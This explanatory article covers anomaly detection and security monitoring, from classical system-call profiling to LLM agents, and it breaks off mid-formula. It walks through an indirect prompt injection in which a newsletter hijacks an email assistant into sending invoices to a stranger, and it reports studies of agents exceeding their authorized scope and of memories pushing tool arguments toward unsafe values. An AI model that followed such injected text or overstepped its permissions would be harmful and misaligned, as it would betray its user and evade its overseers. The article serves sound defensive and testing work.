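# Anomaly detection and security monitoring for generative models and LLM agents

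## How intrusion detection works, and what generative models change

Intrusion detection means inspecting a computer system's records (log entries, network traffic, and the requests that programs make to the operating system) for signs that someone is attacking or misusing it. Some attacks are expected to get past barriers such as firewalls, which apply fixed rules about which connections to allow. An intrusion detection system raises an alert for a person or another program to act on. The field dates to about 1980, and for most of its history it dealt with ordinary software, such as mail servers and login programs.

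Generative models, which produce new text, images or code on request, now run inside many of the systems that defenders monitor, and some operate other software on a user's behalf. How much of the older intrusion detection methods carries over to these models depends on the assumptions those methods were built on about the software they monitored.

Classical detectors decide that something is wrong in one of three ways. A signature detector looks for matches to a list of known attacks. For example, if a common break-in tool always asks a web server for the same odd, non-existent page, a rule that looks for that page name in the log will catch the tool every time, and the alert will come with a name and an explanation. Security researchers also call this misuse detection. Its weakness is that somebody must have seen the attack before. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged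 Programs*, the introduction to a research project, argues that defenders must know about a vulnerability in a powerful system program before they can detect intrusions that exploit it, and that such vulnerabilities are often subtle and hard to find.

An anomaly detector learns a baseline, a description of how the system normally behaves, and flags departures from it. It doesn't need a list of known attacks, so it can flag new kinds. If a payroll clerk has logged in from the same office on weekday mornings for two years, a login at three in the morning from another country departs from the baseline. That login may still be harmless, for example if the clerk is on holiday.

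Specification-based detection uses a written baseline instead of a learned one. Someone writes rules for what a program is supposed to do, and the detector flags anything the rules do not permit. A printing program might be allowed to read files in the print queue and write to its own log. If it writes to the password file, the detector flags a violation, regardless of which flaw the attacker used. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt wrote specifications for 15 Unix programs that run with full administrator privileges no matter who starts them, and built a system that checked the operating system's audit records against the rules in real time. They report that the approach covers attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. The drawback is that someone has to write a separate specification for each program.

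### Learning a profile: from users to system calls

Dorothy Denning gave the profile idea its general form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that exploiting a weakness in a system means using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use should reveal the exploit. In her model, the system writes a record whenever a subject (a user, or a program acting for one) does something to an object such as a file. A profile summarizes those records as statistics, such as failed logins per hour or the processor time a program uses. One of her simplest tests keeps the mean and standard deviation of such a quantity and flags any new value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. If behaviour has not changed, then by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1/*d*² of values can fall that far out (one in sixteen for *d* = 4), whatever the shape of the distribution.

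People are hard to profile because they change jobs and habits. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead. They monitored system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system to open a file, read from it or reserve memory. A program does damage by making system calls, so an attack that works through a program should show up there. They monitored only programs running with administrator powers, which are the most dangerous and are easier to profile because their range of behaviour is limited and fairly stable.

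Their method is small enough to work through by hand. Take one normal run of a program, which makes these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call mmap maps a file or a block of memory into the program's reach, and getrlimit asks how much of some resource the program may use.) Slide a window along the trace and write down, for each call, which calls followed it one, two and three places later. The result is the database of normal behaviour:

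| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |
| close | – | – | – |

Now a new run comes in, with a single change: the fourth call is open where it used to be mmap.

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

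Checking every pair against the database turns up four mismatches. In the normal run, open was never followed by another open one or three places later, read was never followed by open two places later, and open was never followed by getrlimit two places later. A trace of length *L* with a lookahead of *k* contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22 per cent. Every call in the new run also appears in the old one, so the mismatches come only from the order of the calls.

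For a real test, Forrest and colleagues chose sendmail, a mail server with varied behaviour and several documented attacks. They sent it 112 artificial messages of different lengths, contents and destinations, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. The database had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. They estimated that it covered about 0.00005 per cent of the theoretically possible patterns. This low coverage matters as much as the database's stability, because if normal runs had produced every possible sequence, no run could have looked abnormal.

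With the longest window they tried, one intrusion that tampered with files through sendmail produced 5.2 per cent abnormal sequences against that baseline. Four runs of another, which injected the attacker's code into the running program, produced between 1.7 and 5.3 per cent. An attack through an old address alias called "decode" produced 0.3 per cent. They also traced a fault that involved no attacker, a forwarding loop in which two mailboxes kept passing the same message back and forth, and it produced 2.3 per cent. The loop therefore had a higher share of abnormal sequences than the decode attack and one run of the code-injection attack, so a threshold low enough to catch all the attacks would also have caught the loop.

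Forrest and colleagues called their results preliminary. They set no threshold, so they had no false alarms to count, and they composed their own examples of normal mail. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) added baselines from programs in live use. The method also ignores the values that a program passes with each call, so opening one file looks the same as opening any other. It will almost certainly miss an attack during which the program keeps making its usual calls. Forrest and colleagues gave two examples, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and a race condition, in which the attacker grabs a file just before a program locks it down. Written rules can sometimes express what a learned profile of call order cannot, and Ko and colleagues reported that theirs caught violations caused by bad synchronisation between programs.

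### Three shapes of anomaly

The forwarding loop and the stolen password are odd in different ways, and a detector built for one kind of anomaly can miss another. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of methods across many fields, sorts anomalies into three types that are still commonly used.

A point anomaly is a single record that stands out from all the others, like a card payment far larger than any the cardholder has made before. A contextual anomaly is a record that is unusual in its context but would be normal in another. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $100 in an ordinary week and $1,000 in Christmas week, so that spending $1,000 in a week in July would be anomalous. To detect this, someone must have decided beforehand to treat the date as context. A collective anomaly is a group of related records that are unusual together,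 although each is normal alone. Their computing example is a log in which an overflow of a program's memory, a remote login and a file transfer occur together, which is a typical sign of a break-in followed by data theft. Each of these events also occurs separately in the same log without raising concern.

Intrusions in system-call traces are collective anomalies, and Chandola and colleagues conclude that methods built for single records do not apply to them. They also observe that most research on algorithms had addressed simple anomalies, although the interesting ones in most applications are complex.

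Most detectors output a score and let the operator choose the cut-off for raising an alert. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, and it depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision, so a paper that reports only AUROC doesn't show what share of alerts would be real.

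### Why learned detectors disappointed in practice

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network traffic, but network operators mostly used signatures. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010).

Sommer and Paxson's central point is that machine learning works well when a system has examples of every category and has to decide which one a new case resembles, as a spam filter does. An anomaly detector, by contrast, sees only normal traffic in training and must recognise what does not belong, which would require the training data to contain everything normal. When the data are incomplete, the detector reports activity it has not seen before, which is usually innocent. The operator still has to determine whether the unusual activity is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this distance between detecting something unusual and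 identifying an attack a semantic gap.

Errors also do more harm in security than in the fields where machine learning had succeeded. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Chandola and colleagues add that when the data run to millions of records, a false-alarm rate of a few per cent is enough to overwhelm the analyst.

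Network traffic also varies widely. Sommer and Paxson noted that even within one network, basic quantities such as bandwidth and connection length swing widely over short periods, so a baseline must either allow a wide range of values or fail to match normal traffic. Attackers make this worse because they can study what counts as normal and stay close to it. Sommer and Paxson did not dismiss machine learning for security, but they advised builders to choose a narrow target, understand the purpose of the system they monitor, and be able to explain what each alert means. The sendmail work fits this advice fairly well because it monitored one program at a time, and each program did a limited number of things.

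### An email assistant

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for each token (a fragment of text) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves chance, which is one reason the same request can produce different replies.

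By itself, such a model only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Ordinary software runs the loop. It gives the model a request and a list of available tools, and the model writes either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The software executes the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model writes a final answer.

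Suppose that the office manager of a small firm has an email assistant of this kind, with one tool that searches the mailbox, one that opens a message and one that sends mail. On Tuesday she asks it to go through the day's unread mail, forward any bills to the firm's accountant and tell her what is left. The session might run like this:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_mail | unread, received today | a list of four messages |
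| 2–5 | read_message | each of the four in turn | an electricity bill, a builder's invoice, a meeting request, a newsletter |
| 6 | send_message | to the accountant, with the electricity bill | sent |
| 7 | send_message | to the accountant, with the builder's invoice | sent |

The assistant then tells the manager that a meeting request and a newsletter remain. The trajectory of the session is the ordered record of all this, including her request, any visible reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It serves roughly the same purpose for an agent as the system-call trace did for sendmail.

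Suppose the newsletter comes from a stranger who has added a passage telling the assistant to send the firm's invoices to an outside address. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document or a tool result, as it does here, rather than from the user. If the model follows the instructions, it has become a hijacked agent, one that pursues the attacker's goal. At step 7 it sends the builder's invoice to the stranger, and the summary for the manager may well read the same as before.

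The two trajectories contain the same tools in the same order and differ only in one argument of one call. A database like the one Forrest and colleagues built, filled with tool names instead of system calls, would therefore find no mismatch between them. Recording the arguments helps, but unfamiliar recipients are common in an office that gains customers and changes suppliers. In Chandola's terms, the bad call is a contextual anomaly. Sending an invoice to an outside address is fine if the manager asked for it, and the context needed to judge the call is the English sentence she typed a minute earlier. A signature would catch the newsletter only if someone had already recorded that passage or one very like it, and the stranger can phrase the same instruction in many ways.

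### Assumptions that no longer hold

Official guidance is little help with such a case, because the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) from NIST, the US standards institute, predates LLM agents. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but never finalised it and has since retired the draft. In a 2022 planning note, it said the comments it had gathered no longer applied to the relevant technologies or threat models. The older methods rely on three assumptions about the monitored system, and the email assistant violates all three.

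One assumption is that the system repeats itself. Forrest and colleagues explained that their baseline was stable because the code of most programs is static and system calls occur at fixed places in it. The assistant's tool calls have no fixed places. Given the same request and the same mailbox, it might search twice, judge the newsletter by its subject line without opening it, or send both bills in one message, all of which are correct. A baseline that allows every correct variation approaches the point where everything counts as normal and the baseline is useless, while a tighter one raises alarms about correct work. The software that runs the loop is still an ordinary program, so defenders can still profile its system calls. That may reveal someone breaking into the machine, but it will not reveal the misdirected invoice, because emailing an accountant and emailing a stranger use much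 the same system calls.

Another assumption is that someone can write down the correct behaviour. Ko and colleagues could do this for 15 programs because each had a fixed job, but the assistant gets a new job with each request. A rule that it may write only to the accountant suits Tuesday's request but is wrong an hour later, when the manager wants to answer the builder. A rule that it may write only to people in the address book would stop the stranger and also block the first reply to every new customer. The firm can still safely forbid some actions outright, such as emptying the mailbox. But no one has a formal definition of "any bills" that covers what suppliers actually send, and the difficulty of writing one is a large part of why the firm uses a language model for the task instead of a script.

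The last is that data and instructions are separate. Older attacks broke this separation too. Intruders got their own code into a running sendmail with an overlong log entry that spilled over into the program's memory, so that data turned into instructions. That took a programming error, which a patch could repair, and the foreign code could be detected because it made foreign system calls. A language model receives the manager's request, the descriptions of the tools and the newsletter as one run of tokens. Whether it treats a given sentence as an order or as material to summarise depends on what it learned in training. Developers do train models to rank a user's words above words found in a document, which helps, but the training gives the model only a tendency and does not strictly separate the two. The hijacked assistant runs no foreign code. It calls a tool that it is supposed to call,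 with permissions that the manager gave it. The most similar sendmail attack is probably the one through the "decode" alias, where incoming mail could change files on the server through a feature that was working as installed. That attack also left the faintest trace, at 0.3 per cent.

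## What counts as an anomaly when correct outputs vary

An anomaly is a departure from a stated reference. For sendmail, the reference was a table of call patterns. Such a table would be of little use for the email assistant because the assistant's correct sessions differ so much. The reference that could replace it depends partly on where the variation comes from and how much of it an operator can remove.

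### Why the same request gives different replies

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how often it draws something other than the most likely token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at *T* = 1 and become about 0.69 and 0.31 at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. Small chances of a different token add up over a long reply. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 50 steps, the software will pick it all 50 times in only about 0.5% of replies (0.9⁵⁰).

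Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling, but in practice the replies still differ. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

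The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chip splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no user can see or control. If two tokens are almost tied, a change in the last digits can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

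Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 replies were identical. With this change, a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a later version.

Changing the hardware brings the differences back. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises work by Yuan and colleagues, who varied the type and number of chips and the batch size. With the most likely token always chosen, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 configurations, and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the numerical effect is negligible for tokens with probabilities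 near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so it matters mainly where no token was clearly the most likely.

Changing a prompt's wording can also change the output, and deterministic serving can't prevent this because the input is different. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase factual and mathematical questions, discarded paraphrases whose meaning had shifted, and put the rest to 13 models without random sampling. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 per cent, but answers to up to 23 per cent of questions switched between right and wrong, and models gave conflicting answers in up to 47 per cent of the paraphrase sets. Most of the models were fairly old (the newest included GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3), so current rates may differ.

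Agents can also vary in the actions they take when given the same question. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents built on four models tools for searching and reading documents, then ran each agent ten times on each of 200 questions. The ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used tasks closer to the email assistant's, with simulated mail, calendar and contact tools that always returned the same result for the same call. To compare tool order between two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. This similarity averaged 0.87. For arguments, Yagubyan divided the number of values that two matching steps shared by the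 number of distinct values across both, and the average was 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time. The study was small, with 19 tasks and six models that are no longer new, but it is plausible that tool order is fairly stable, arguments less so, and text hardly at all.

The correct and hijacked Tuesday sessions from the previous section use the same tools in the same order, so their tool similarity is 1. Their last calls have the same attachment but different recipients, so they share one of three distinct values. If the other six calls are identical, the average argument similarity is (6 + ⅓)/7, or about 0.90, well above the 0.69 that Yagubyan found between ordinary repeats. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but by this measure the hijacked session looks like an unusually faithful repeat.

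### Four references

For a given input *x*, normal behaviour is a distribution over outputs, *P*(*y* | *x*), in which many values of *y* may be correct. An anomaly can be defined relative to that distribution, the agent's past behaviour, a written set of rules, or the user's request.

Almost every complete reply is rare as a string, so an operator who uses the model's own distribution to detect anomalies needs a function *g* that sorts outputs into kinds that matter, such as by the recipient of an email. An output *y* to a request *x* is anomalous if *P*(*g*(*y*) | *x*) falls below some small threshold. The operator can estimate that probability by running the same request many times and counting how often each kind of output occurs. This catches behaviour that the model would seldom repeat, and such instability is some evidence of error. In Mehta's experiment, agents were right 82 to 87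 per cent of the time on questions where they used at most two action sequences, and 41 to 65 per cent where they used four or more.

Rarity is still a poor guide to harm. The eight replies that gave Feynman's birthplace as New York City were rare but correct, since Queens is part of the city. Common outputs can also be bad. On 5.5 to 10 per cent of questions, depending on the model, Mehta's agents behaved consistently but their majority answer was marked wrong. Some of those answers were correct in a form that the scoring missed. Prompt injection makes the problem worse because the stranger's newsletter is part of *x*. If the model tends to follow injected instructions, sending the invoice to the stranger is a high-probability output for that input.

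A baseline of past behaviour compares a new session with sessions that the same agent or account has actually run, rather than with hypothetical repeats. The operator picks a quantity *f*, such as the number of messages opened or how often a recipient has appeared before. A new session is anomalous if only a very small share of past sessions, below a set threshold, had a value of *f* as extreme. This catches the first use of a tool, a sudden jump in volume or an unfamiliar address. It also flags new but legitimate work, and it misses harm that looks like the agent's ordinary work. For example, it won't flag an agent for reading more mail than it needs if the agent has done so since it was installed. A new version of the model can also shift the whole baseline at once, and confirming such a shift takes a statistical test over many sessions.

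When written rules specify which calls and arguments an agent may use, a trajectory is anomalous if it contains any call the rules don't permit, even if the agent makes that call every day. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv recommends roughly this approach, in which the system stops an agent that tries something outside its scope or asks for a decision. Rules miss any harm that an agent can do with permitted calls, which can be considerable for an email assistant allowed to write to new customers.

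The user's request is the hardest of the four to write down. Let *C*(*r*) be the set of trajectories that the person who made request *r* would accept as carrying it out. A trajectory is anomalous if it lies outside *C*(*r*). By this definition, the misdirected invoice is anomalous because the manager asked for it to go to the accountant. But nobody can list *C*(*r*), so a person or another model has to judge each case, and judges can disagree. A detector built on the request also misses harmful requests. If a clerk who is about to leave the company asks the assistant to send the customer list to a private address, a trajectory that does so is in *C*(*r*), and the detector won't flag it.

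### One session, judged four ways

Suppose the manager again asks the assistant to forward the day's bills to the accountant. The firm's written rules let the assistant send mail to anyone but forbid it from opening messages more than 30 days old. The newsletter again contains the stranger's instructions, and this model usually follows them. Three calls in the session stand out.

| Call | Model's own distribution | Agent's past behaviour | Written rules | Manager's request |
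|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the French word "facture" as well as "bill" | rare | new | permitted | fits |
| Opens a two-month-old message to check the builder's bank details | common | common | forbidden | arguable |
| Sends the builder's invoice to the stranger | common, given the newsletter | new recipient | permitted | violates it |

No two columns give the same results for all three calls. The model's own distribution flags only the French search, which is harmless, and misses the theft. Past behaviour flags both the theft and the search. The written rules flag only the old message, which the assistant may have opened sensibly, to avoid paying the wrong account. A comparison with the request flags the theft, but its result for the old message depends on the judge's opinion.

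Combining references helps with some of these cases. A recipient who is both unfamiliar and unmentioned by the manager is more suspicious than one who is only unfamiliar or only unmentioned. Combining references doesn't settle the case of the old message, where the disagreement is about what the assistant should do.

### Profiles built for employees

Many companies run software that learns how each employee's account normally behaves. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a column by a field security chief at the vendor Exabeam, explains why this software works badly on agents. Profiles of people rely on regular hours, familiar locations and a steady set of applications. An agent may have good reason to be active at three in the morning, when an employee's login might look suspicious. It can also contact dozens of services within seconds as part of a single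 job.

Delegated credentials can make an intruder harder to detect. When an agent works through its user's account, the log records its actions under her name, and her profile mixes two very different patterns. Denning's simple test, for example, flags values more than four standard deviations from the mean. If the office manager opens about 40 messages a day with a standard deviation of 10, the alarm sounds above 80. If the assistant also works in her account every other day, half the days show about 40 messages and half about 400. The mean rises to 220 and the standard deviation to about 180, so the alarm sounds only above 940. An intruder could then copy 900 of her messages in a day without setting it off.

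Even a separate profile may not distinguish an attacker from an agent that has exceeded its limits. Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ told IT Brew that an outsider working through an AI agent might behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its guardrails. He advises looking at what happened before and after the attempted access.

Vendors emphasise this case and have a commercial interest in it. Neither article offers measurements. The mismatch they describe is real enough, though, and giving each agent its own identity and baseline is sound advice. Yagubyan's results suggest that such a baseline could describe an agent's usual order of tools fairly well, but its usual arguments much less well. The TechRadar column also recommends checking whether a sequence of actions fits the agent's intended objective, which a baseline of past behaviour cannot do alone.

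### Leaving the permitted scope without an attacker

Agents often take extra steps like the check on the builder's bank details. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for them. It defines an agent's permitted scope as *B* = (*D*, *T*, *S*, *H*), the data it may read, the tools it may use, the extent of the task, and how long its actions may continue. For each action *a*, φ(*a*, *B*) is 1 if the action breaks the boundary and 0 if it does not. Authorization drift occurs when φ is 1 for at least one action in a trajectory and no attacker caused it. The boundary comes from the environment's policy and from implicit professional norms, so the definition combines written rules with a judgement about the request.

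The test has 648 tasks. Each has a permitted way to finish and several tempting actions that the task does not need. In one task, a user asks for a scheduling poll to be created, closed once four people have voted, and followed by a report of the winning time. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all that, then sent calendar invitations and saved a summary, neither of which the user had requested. Its closing message disclosed both actions. Software counted the violations by comparing each tool call with a prepared list of unauthorized calls.

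Across 13 models and 25,207 trajectories, the models that completed over 90 per cent of tasks left their permitted scope in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. The most common violation was reading more data than the task needed. Llama 4 Maverick left its scope in only 3 per cent of runs, but it completed only 27 per cent of tasks, so its low rate may reflect how little it got done. At least one run finished without a violation on 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, so leaving the permitted scope was generally not necessary.

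The most useful result for anomaly detection is that models often overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. In the three models with the highest rates, tasks that led to drift in at least one of four runs did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of runs on average. A detector that looks for rare outputs or departures from the agent's history would come to treat most of these unauthorized calls as normal.

The rates measure how agents respond to temptation, not how often they overstep in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues accepted a task automatically only if at least two of eight trial runs showed drift. A model revised the tasks that failed, with instructions to strengthen weak temptations, if necessary by adding to a tool's result a field that suggested an action. In the scheduling task, one such field marked a calendar invitation as recommended. Cao and colleagues distinguish these fields from prompt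 injections because the fields contain no command, but the difference is small.

There are also reasons to doubt some of the labels. One annotator audited 20 of the tasks and found that only 14 met the criteria for a workable permitted path and 12 passed on every point. Three language models also judged whether the first violation in each of 600 drifting trajectories had served the task, and the majority verdict was yes in 97 per cent of cases. The judges agreed 92.4 per cent of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.045. Together, these figures imply that random labels assigned at the same overall rates would have agreed about 92.0 per cent of the time. Kappa was 0.085 for a companion set of labels on the reasons for the failures. This low agreement weakens the claim that agents overstep because they are trying to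 help, but it does not affect the drift rates, which come from the prepared lists.

### Valid calls with altered arguments

An agent can also choose the right tool, stay within its permissions and still pass the tool a bad value. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong et al., 2026) studies agents that keep notes about their users between sessions. In one example, the agent has a note that the user likes to skim novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, the agent sets the validation mode to "quick", although the job needs "comprehensive". Both settings are valid, but the note about novels is irrelevant to the catalogue.

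To isolate the effect, Dabas and colleagues ran each of 105 professional scenarios with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. For each scenario, they listed the call arguments that matter for performance, safety, security or regulation. The degradation rate is the share of those arguments whose values are worse than in the no-memory run. Across eight models, the average rate ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones.

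These calls would pass a rule that lists valid values. Comparing them with the agent's history would not expose the problem either, because the agent may well make the same choice every time while the memory remains. Checking them against the request helps only a little, since a user who asks for a catalogue merge is unlikely to mention validation modes, and a judge would have to know what the job requires. The researchers could see the change because they had also run the same request without the memories. An operator could make the same comparison but would have to run the model again.

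Dabas and colleagues refined their scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so their results also represent a worst case. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as a memory containing the same word as a tool's setting. When they used memories written for other scenarios instead, the excess drift over neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4.

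They also scanned 6,062 real tools in a public registry and flagged 608 whose arguments looked susceptible. In follow-up tests on copies of the tools, they induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and in 3 of 50 others. One of the affected calls created a code repository for software subject to US health-privacy law, and the biased memories changed the repository's visibility from private to public.

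## Testing a system that does not repeat itself

A tester checks ordinary software by running it on a fixed input and comparing the output with the expected one. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, and the simplest kind is a list of right answers. Nobody can write such a list for the email assistant, because its correct sessions vary too much. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", so a test has to accept a range of good outputs and still reject the bad ones.

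The oracle problem is the lack of a usable way to tell whether a system's output is correct. People can label the right answers by hand for a small test, but this rarely works on a large scale. Terragni argues in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) that language model failures can be sparse and depend on small differences in phrasing, so testers often need millions of inputs to be confident in a system.

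### Checking what the agent changed

An agent's actions are usually easier to check than its words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a test run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For Tuesday's request, a tester can build a mock mailbox with the four messages, let the assistant work on it, and then run a short program to check the sent folder and confirm that the assistant sent both bills to the accountant.

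This check would also pass an assistant that sent the builder's invoice to the accountant and then to the stranger. The tester therefore also needs to check for side effects, by comparing the mailbox before and after the run and failing the run if anything else has changed. Some side effects do not change the final state. Unnecessary reading, the most common violation in Cao and colleagues' test, appears only in the record of tool calls.

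Checks written in code are fast and repeatable, but they can reject good solutions that their author didn't foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the checking program looked in only one location. If a capable model fails all 100 trials of a task, Anthropic advises suspecting the task first. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, analyses transcripts as well as pass rates, partly because a bug can stop an agent from solving a task and make the agent look less capable than it is.

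Code cannot easily check whether the assistant's summary is accurate and clear. A second language model can grade it against written criteria, but its grades vary between runs, and someone has to check them against human grades. Grades from human experts are the standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect. In security tests, a model grader may read the same planted text as the agent, so an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the grader too.

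### Metamorphic tests

Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs relate as they should, which may be clear even when nobody can say what the right output is. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels reviews as positive or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same sentiment should not change the label, so the tester runs the program on both versions and reports a failure if the labels differ. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that automates this for language models and lists the failing pairs.

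A tester could use these relations for the email assistant:

| Change to the test | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Put the four messages in a different order | Both bills still go to the accountant |
| Reword the manager's request | Same recipients, same attachments |
| Add a third bill | The accountant also receives the third bill |
| Plant instructions in the newsletter | Same recipients, same attachments |

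The last row is a security test, because a hijacked assistant would break the relation. Dabas and colleagues used similar logic when they ran the same request with and without irrelevant memories.

A broken relation can be a false alarm, because a small change in wording can change the meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 937 violations. It labels the same rate, about 60 per cent, as both true positives and false positives, so false alarms made up either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the violations. The paper attributes most of the false alarms to the limits of metamorphic testing on language in general. The method also misses any fault that affects both versions equally, so an assistant that always sends bills to the wrong accountant would satisfy every row of the table.

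One pair of runs is not enough to test an agent, since two runs of the same version can also differ. The tester has to run each version several times and compare the pass rates. Suppose the assistant succeeds in 18 of 20 runs with the original request and in 15 of 20 with the reworded one. The difference is 15 percentage points, but its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 12 points, so the rewording may have had no effect.

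### How much a number of runs can show

A measured pass rate is an estimate of an underlying rate. If the assistant passes 18 of 20 runs, the measured rate *p̂* is 0.9 and its standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), or 6.7 percentage points. The textbook 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here means from 77 to 103 per cent. A pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the approximation has failed. The Wilson interval is more suitable for small samples and extreme rates. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

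(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 18 passes in 20 runs, this gives an interval of about 70 to 97 per cent for the pass rate. An operator with this result cannot tell whether the assistant fails 30 per cent of the time or 3 per cent. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent.

A test without any failures also leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 runs, that chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. The bound is approximately 3/*n*. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an assistant fails less than once in 10,000 sessions would take about 30,000 sessions without a failure.

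Attackers are more likely to succeed if they repeat an attack. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, it works at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An attack with a 1 per cent success rate has a 22 per cent chance of working at least once in 25 tries, and a 63 per cent chance in 100.

For a user who relies on the agent every day, repetition has the opposite effect. An assistant that passes a task 90 per cent of the time will pass it eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). Developers call the chance of at least one success in *k* trials pass@*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed pass^*k*. Pass@*k* may suit a programmer who can test several proposed fixes and keep one that works, but pass^*k* is the better measure for the office manager's bills.

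### Clustered results

These formulas assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the tester writes 20 tasks and runs each ten times. The assistant passes 18 tasks every time and fails the other two every time, which makes 180 passes in 200 runs. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. But the tester learned nothing from the repeat runs about how the assistant would do on other tasks, so the effective sample is 20.

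Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. A cluster is a group of results that may be related, here the ten runs of one task. If *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are two scores in the same cluster, *s̄* is the overall average and *n* is the total number of scores, then

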